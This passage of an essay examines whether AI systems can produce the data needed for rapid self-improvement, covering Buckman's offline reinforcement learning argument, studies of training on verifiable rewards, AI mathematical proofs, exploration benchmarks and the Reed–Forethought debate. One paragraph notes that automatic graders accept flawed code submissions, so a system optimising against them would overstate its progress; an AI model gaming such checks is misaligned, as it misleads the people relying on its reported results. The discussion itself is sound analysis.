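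The evidence the paper cites on this can support either side. Buckman and colleagues report that in Atari experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, naive algorithms did well when the dataset was extremely large and diverse, but collapsed when it was smaller or less exploratory. So an algorithm with no protection against the worst case can still avoid it. But the dataset had to be diverse, and in his 2023 argument Buckman asks who or what will supply that diversity.

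A bigger gap is that the theorems are about fixed datasets, while a system that improves itself could run experiments and train on the results. The paper offers a way to think about this case. Many reinforcement learning programs store recent experience in a replay buffer, train on it for a while, then collect more and train again. Buckman and colleagues suggest that the buffer is a "temporarily fixed" dataset during each stretch of training. On their account, such programs do poorly when they take many training steps for each new interaction because the extra steps bring the policy closer to the one a naive algorithm would choose from the buffer alone. They propose that some pessimism might allow more training on the same data, but they leave testing this to future work.

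AI companies train models in a loosely similar way. A model learns from a dataset that stays the same for a while, people and the model produce new material, and the next round of training uses it. The theory is relevant to each round, but rapid self-improvement would happen over a series of rounds, and its outcome would depend on what the new material covers.

The new material needn't cover everything. If a system's own attempts vary a little around its current policy, it can learn from them which small variations do better, adopt one, and vary that in turn. Some widely used methods work roughly like this, including PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. Buckman and colleagues distinguish this caution from their own, which compares a policy with a fixed dataset. In PPO the reference point moves as the policy improves, so a long series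 of cautious steps can end far from the original policy.

Small steps work only if each one brings a measurable gain. They fail on the lock with 20 dials, where the first 19 correct settings earn nothing, so a learner that watches only the reward can't tell them from wrong ones. If better AI mostly comes from small changes that show up in tests, a system could improve a great deal without any general solution to exploration. If the important advances are more like the lock, with a long stretch of work before any sign of success, the doubts of 2023 are much more convincing. Nothing in the 2020 paper indicates which is more likely.

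### Later posts

Buckman's later posts cover other subjects. One introduces Manifest AI, and its subtitle mentions an open-source GPU kernel, a piece of code for the chips that run AI models. Another, "Context Is More Than A Length-Measuring Contest", is about context, the text a model can take in at once. According to its subtitle, the amount of context matters less than how well the model can use it.

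The posts' titles and subtitles don't mention self-improvement, so they don't show whether Buckman has changed or reaffirmed his position. Long context is somewhat relevant to exploration, though that too is an interpretation. The learner at the lock needs at most 61 runs only because it remembers up to 60 failures. A model that can keep and use a long record of its own attempts has the memory for that kind of search, but it still has to choose what to try in a situation it has never met.

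## Can AI systems make the data they need to improve?

Buckman argued in 2023 that people build the good datasets and that nobody knows how to automate that work. AI companies now rely heavily on training in which the model produces much of its own data. Whether this answers his argument depends on how far such training can take a model beyond what it could already do.

### How a model trains on its own answers

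Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and training makes the successful answers more likely. People usually supply the problems and the checker, but the model writes the worked solutions.

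GRPO, a common version, compares answers to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, they all score 0, which is the same difficulty the lock with 20 dials poses. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from that problem.

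### Does the training add abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training gives models new abilities or only makes them use old ones more reliably. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. So pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all.

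They compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 2,000 hard mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. The table shows the percentage solved.

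| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Both columns can be right, as a small example shows. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training raises one to 80% and lowers the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 40%, but average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

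The original model solved 23 of the 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition at least once. The trained model solved 19 at least once, all of which the original model had also solved. The original model's successes don't seem to be lucky guesses. Yue and his co-authors read its correct answers to 25 very hard questions from an easier benchmark and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the questions.

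They attribute this to a language model's earlier training, which guides the answers it generates. Answers very different from its usual ones are almost always nonsense and get no reward, so reinforcement learning steers the model back towards the kinds of answers it already gave. Training on solutions from a stronger model did extend the range of problems it could solve. That fits Buckman's view fairly well, since the new ability came from better data produced by another model.

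*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) turned the finding into a theorem. It treats a model as a mixture of problem-solving strategies. If strategy $j$ starts with probability $w_j$ and has an average success rate $f_j$, training for a time $\tau$ makes its probability proportional to $w_j e^{\tau f_j}$. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, some strategies become less likely whenever others become more likely. If each strategy is the only way to solve certain problems, every gain in pass@1 makes the model less likely to solve some problem.

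The algebra is correct, but the theorem assumes a fixed list of strategies. Training can only multiply their probabilities, so the theorem can't show whether a real model might build a new strategy.

### Evidence of new strategies

Mingjie Liu, Diao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Yue's in *ProRL* (2025). They trained for longer and reported that the model learned to solve some problems that its starting version failed even with many attempts. Sun, Cao and colleagues wrote in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) that the gains came on tasks where the starting model was weak, such as two-dimensional letter puzzles. But such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which make it hard to tell what the model learned and why.

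Sun and colleagues therefore invented a programming language, based on an old game about sorting robots, and wrote puzzles in it. On one family of puzzles, a small model failed all 128 attempts. Ordinary training with a pass-or-fail reward didn't help, as expected. They then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and after about 100 steps switched back to pass-or-fail. For about 450 more steps, the model still solved under 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose sharply, eventually reaching 100% on new puzzles from the same family.

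So a model can go from never succeeding at a task to mastering it. But people designed the partial credit that got it started. In separate tests on simulating bouncing balls, trained models still did badly when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the two camps. They trained very small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length improved reliability but not pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 even on problems with 15 to 20. Training on the longest problems helped much less. On this account, Yue's mathematics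 and coding problems were too familiar to the models for reinforcement learning to add much new ability.

The clearest evidence that the ability is new comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. Their model learned to shorten strings of symbols by applying one rule at a time. The researchers then gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for the space allowed. On the two hardest levels, the original model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved such problems within 16. Because the rules were known, the researchers could check every step, and they found that the model had learned to combine several steps into one valid shortcut. A larger model did the same with logic circuits. It solved 57 of 160 problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long, within 16 attempts, and correctly used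 one kind of shortcut that the training had never demonstrated or required.

These shortcuts combine existing skills into new procedures, and the results are weaker when a skill is missing. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on basic skills transferred poorly to tasks that needed a skill the model had not practised. Cai and colleagues overcame this kind of obstacle with a little outside help. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, showed it a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point.

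Yue's result therefore describes a common outcome of this training rather than a law. A model can extend its abilities with data it makes itself if it has the necessary parts and the problems are hard enough to teach it something but easy enough that it occasionally succeeds. Someone or something still has to choose those problems, and Cai's method automates much of that choice by measuring how many attempts each problem takes.

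### When a proof checker gives the feedback

Mathematics shows how far AI can get when feedback is nearly perfect. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, until then a central open problem in theoretical computer science. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P equals NP. In the October 2026 post *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson relayed the view of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, that the proof uses a completely new construction.

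The release included a version for Lean, a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from earlier ones. Lean needs no human answer key, so human knowledge doesn't limit what it can confirm. A bad proof also can't get a lucky high score, so a system can pick from a million attempted proofs without needing pessimism. A long proof is easier than the lock with 20 dials in one respect, because a system can prove and check a lemma before finishing the whole argument.

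The proof shows that a system trained largely on human writing can do something humans haven't already done, but it doesn't show how much of the model's skill came from training on its own attempts. People had also picked out the conjecture as worth proving, and Lean can't distinguish important theorems from pointless ones.

### Exploring and choosing experiments

Exploration involves more than solving a stated problem. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests whether a system can learn unfamiliar environments by acting in them. At launch, people could solve every environment, and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, in a run that ARC Prize verified.

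That run used a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, so the software around the model accounts for a good part of the perfect score. But 70.3% is still a huge change in eight months, and it makes it very hard to defend a general claim that AI can't explore. A fair objection is that a puzzle designer guarantees there is something to find and that a person can find it. Research has no such guarantee, and a failed experiment may take weeks of computing instead of a few moves.

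*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), comes closer to research. It gave AI models eight open-ended tasks in AI research and measured how efficiently they used computing power for experiments. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. Efficiency by this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

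A fixed coding agent ran the experiments, while Opus 5.5 designed them and drew the conclusions. This makes the test a good measure of judgement, because skill at coding can't make up for poor choices, but it doesn't measure whether one system can do the whole job. Eight tasks with measurable outcomes also can't cover the decision about which research programme to pursue for the next two years. Even so, Buckman's argument depends on machines lacking the skill to choose experiments, and Opus 5.5 beat strong human competitors in this test.

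### Where the missing data would come from

Better exploration doesn't help much if the system can't try things in the setting where it needs to improve. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) expects this to be the main obstacle. Reed accepts that AI may automate AI research, but doubts that a data centre full of automated researchers would soon become superhuman at everything else. Forethought expects data shortages to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

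Part of the dispute is about how skills transfer. Reed thinks models get good at what they practise, and cites a company that describes building training environments as fixing one observed failure at a time, with an engineer spending about a week on each. Forethought agrees that trained networks transfer their skills poorly. But a learning algorithm can still transfer well. The algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Automated researchers could look for an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does, and then use it for other jobs.

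Reed doubts that they could recognise such an algorithm without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Forethought suggests developing it on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones. This is sensible, and success would be real evidence. But even very different digital tasks can usually be restarted and usually give results quickly. An algorithm that learns well under those conditions might do badly at a job where the only clear result comes after five years.

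Reed's more basic objection is that efficient learning can't make up for missing data. The internet has plenty of advice on raising money or negotiating, but few step-by-step records of people doing either. Learning from this advice is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. In the 2020 paper's terms, the data lack coverage, and adding more text about the subject doesn't provide it.

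Forethought proposes making the records. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience. Reed told Transformer that even with recordings from every employee of the chipmaker TSMC, the first attempt to learn from them would probably fail, and that such delays could add up to years. Companies might also refuse to hand over data that give them an advantage. Forethought thinks they would accept deals that kept the resulting AI for their own use, at least once competitors had done so. That seems plausible for an accounting firm but less likely for an army.

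Simulation might avoid the need for recordings, but somebody has to know whether the simulation is right. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a programming test. If a system improved itself against such a test, its scores would overstate its progress. Some facts, such as what customers will pay for a new product, also don't exist until somebody offers the product to them.

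Forethought replies that an AI company doesn't need to simulate AI research, because it can watch its models do actual research and see where they fail. This is a good reply, but it doesn't apply to medicine or politics.

Forethought adds that much of today's best training data comes from human experts, a source that runs out once AI is better than the experts. Models would also have to learn new techniques without the mass of human tutorials and code from which they learned the old ones. Forethought expects both problems to slow every step of progress by about the same proportion, which wouldn't prevent acceleration. For example, steps that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months if each took 50% longer.

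The conclusion depends on that proportion staying roughly constant. If the handicap doubled with every step, each of the three steps would take 12 months, and progress would not accelerate. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant handicap, but nobody has measured it beyond the human level.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Reed doesn't think superintelligence is impossible, and Forethought concedes that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, particularly if reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI companies, told Transformer that the work depends heavily on scarce human experts. So the scarcity of experts still limits the supply of good data, even in fields where answers are easy to check.

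### How much AI research agents complete

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some idea of how close AI research is to running without people. In October 2026, the company's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work, as Udinmwen (2026) also reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users.

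The figure for code is low even though one can usually test whether such code works and how fast it runs, so easy feedback alone doesn't make a task easy. The tasks also came from people, who presumably didn't hand over everything they do, so completing nearly half of them is far from automating half of AI research. Still, a doubling in seven months is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lack of data has stalled progress here.

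In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to work out whether such gains could sustain themselves. In their models, the answer depends on how strongly an improvement in AI feeds back into further improvement. Suppose a 10% gain leads to another of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains add up to about 20% and then fade out. If each gain led to a larger one, progress would keep accelerating. They roughly estimate that the feedback is currently too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be getting stronger. They also allow for the possibility that AI gets better at AI research benchmarks without improving much at other valuable work, which is close to Reed's worry.

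Two of the paper's authors work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In a later note, they list data, computing power and the need for experiments among the things that could make an acceleration fizzle out. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.
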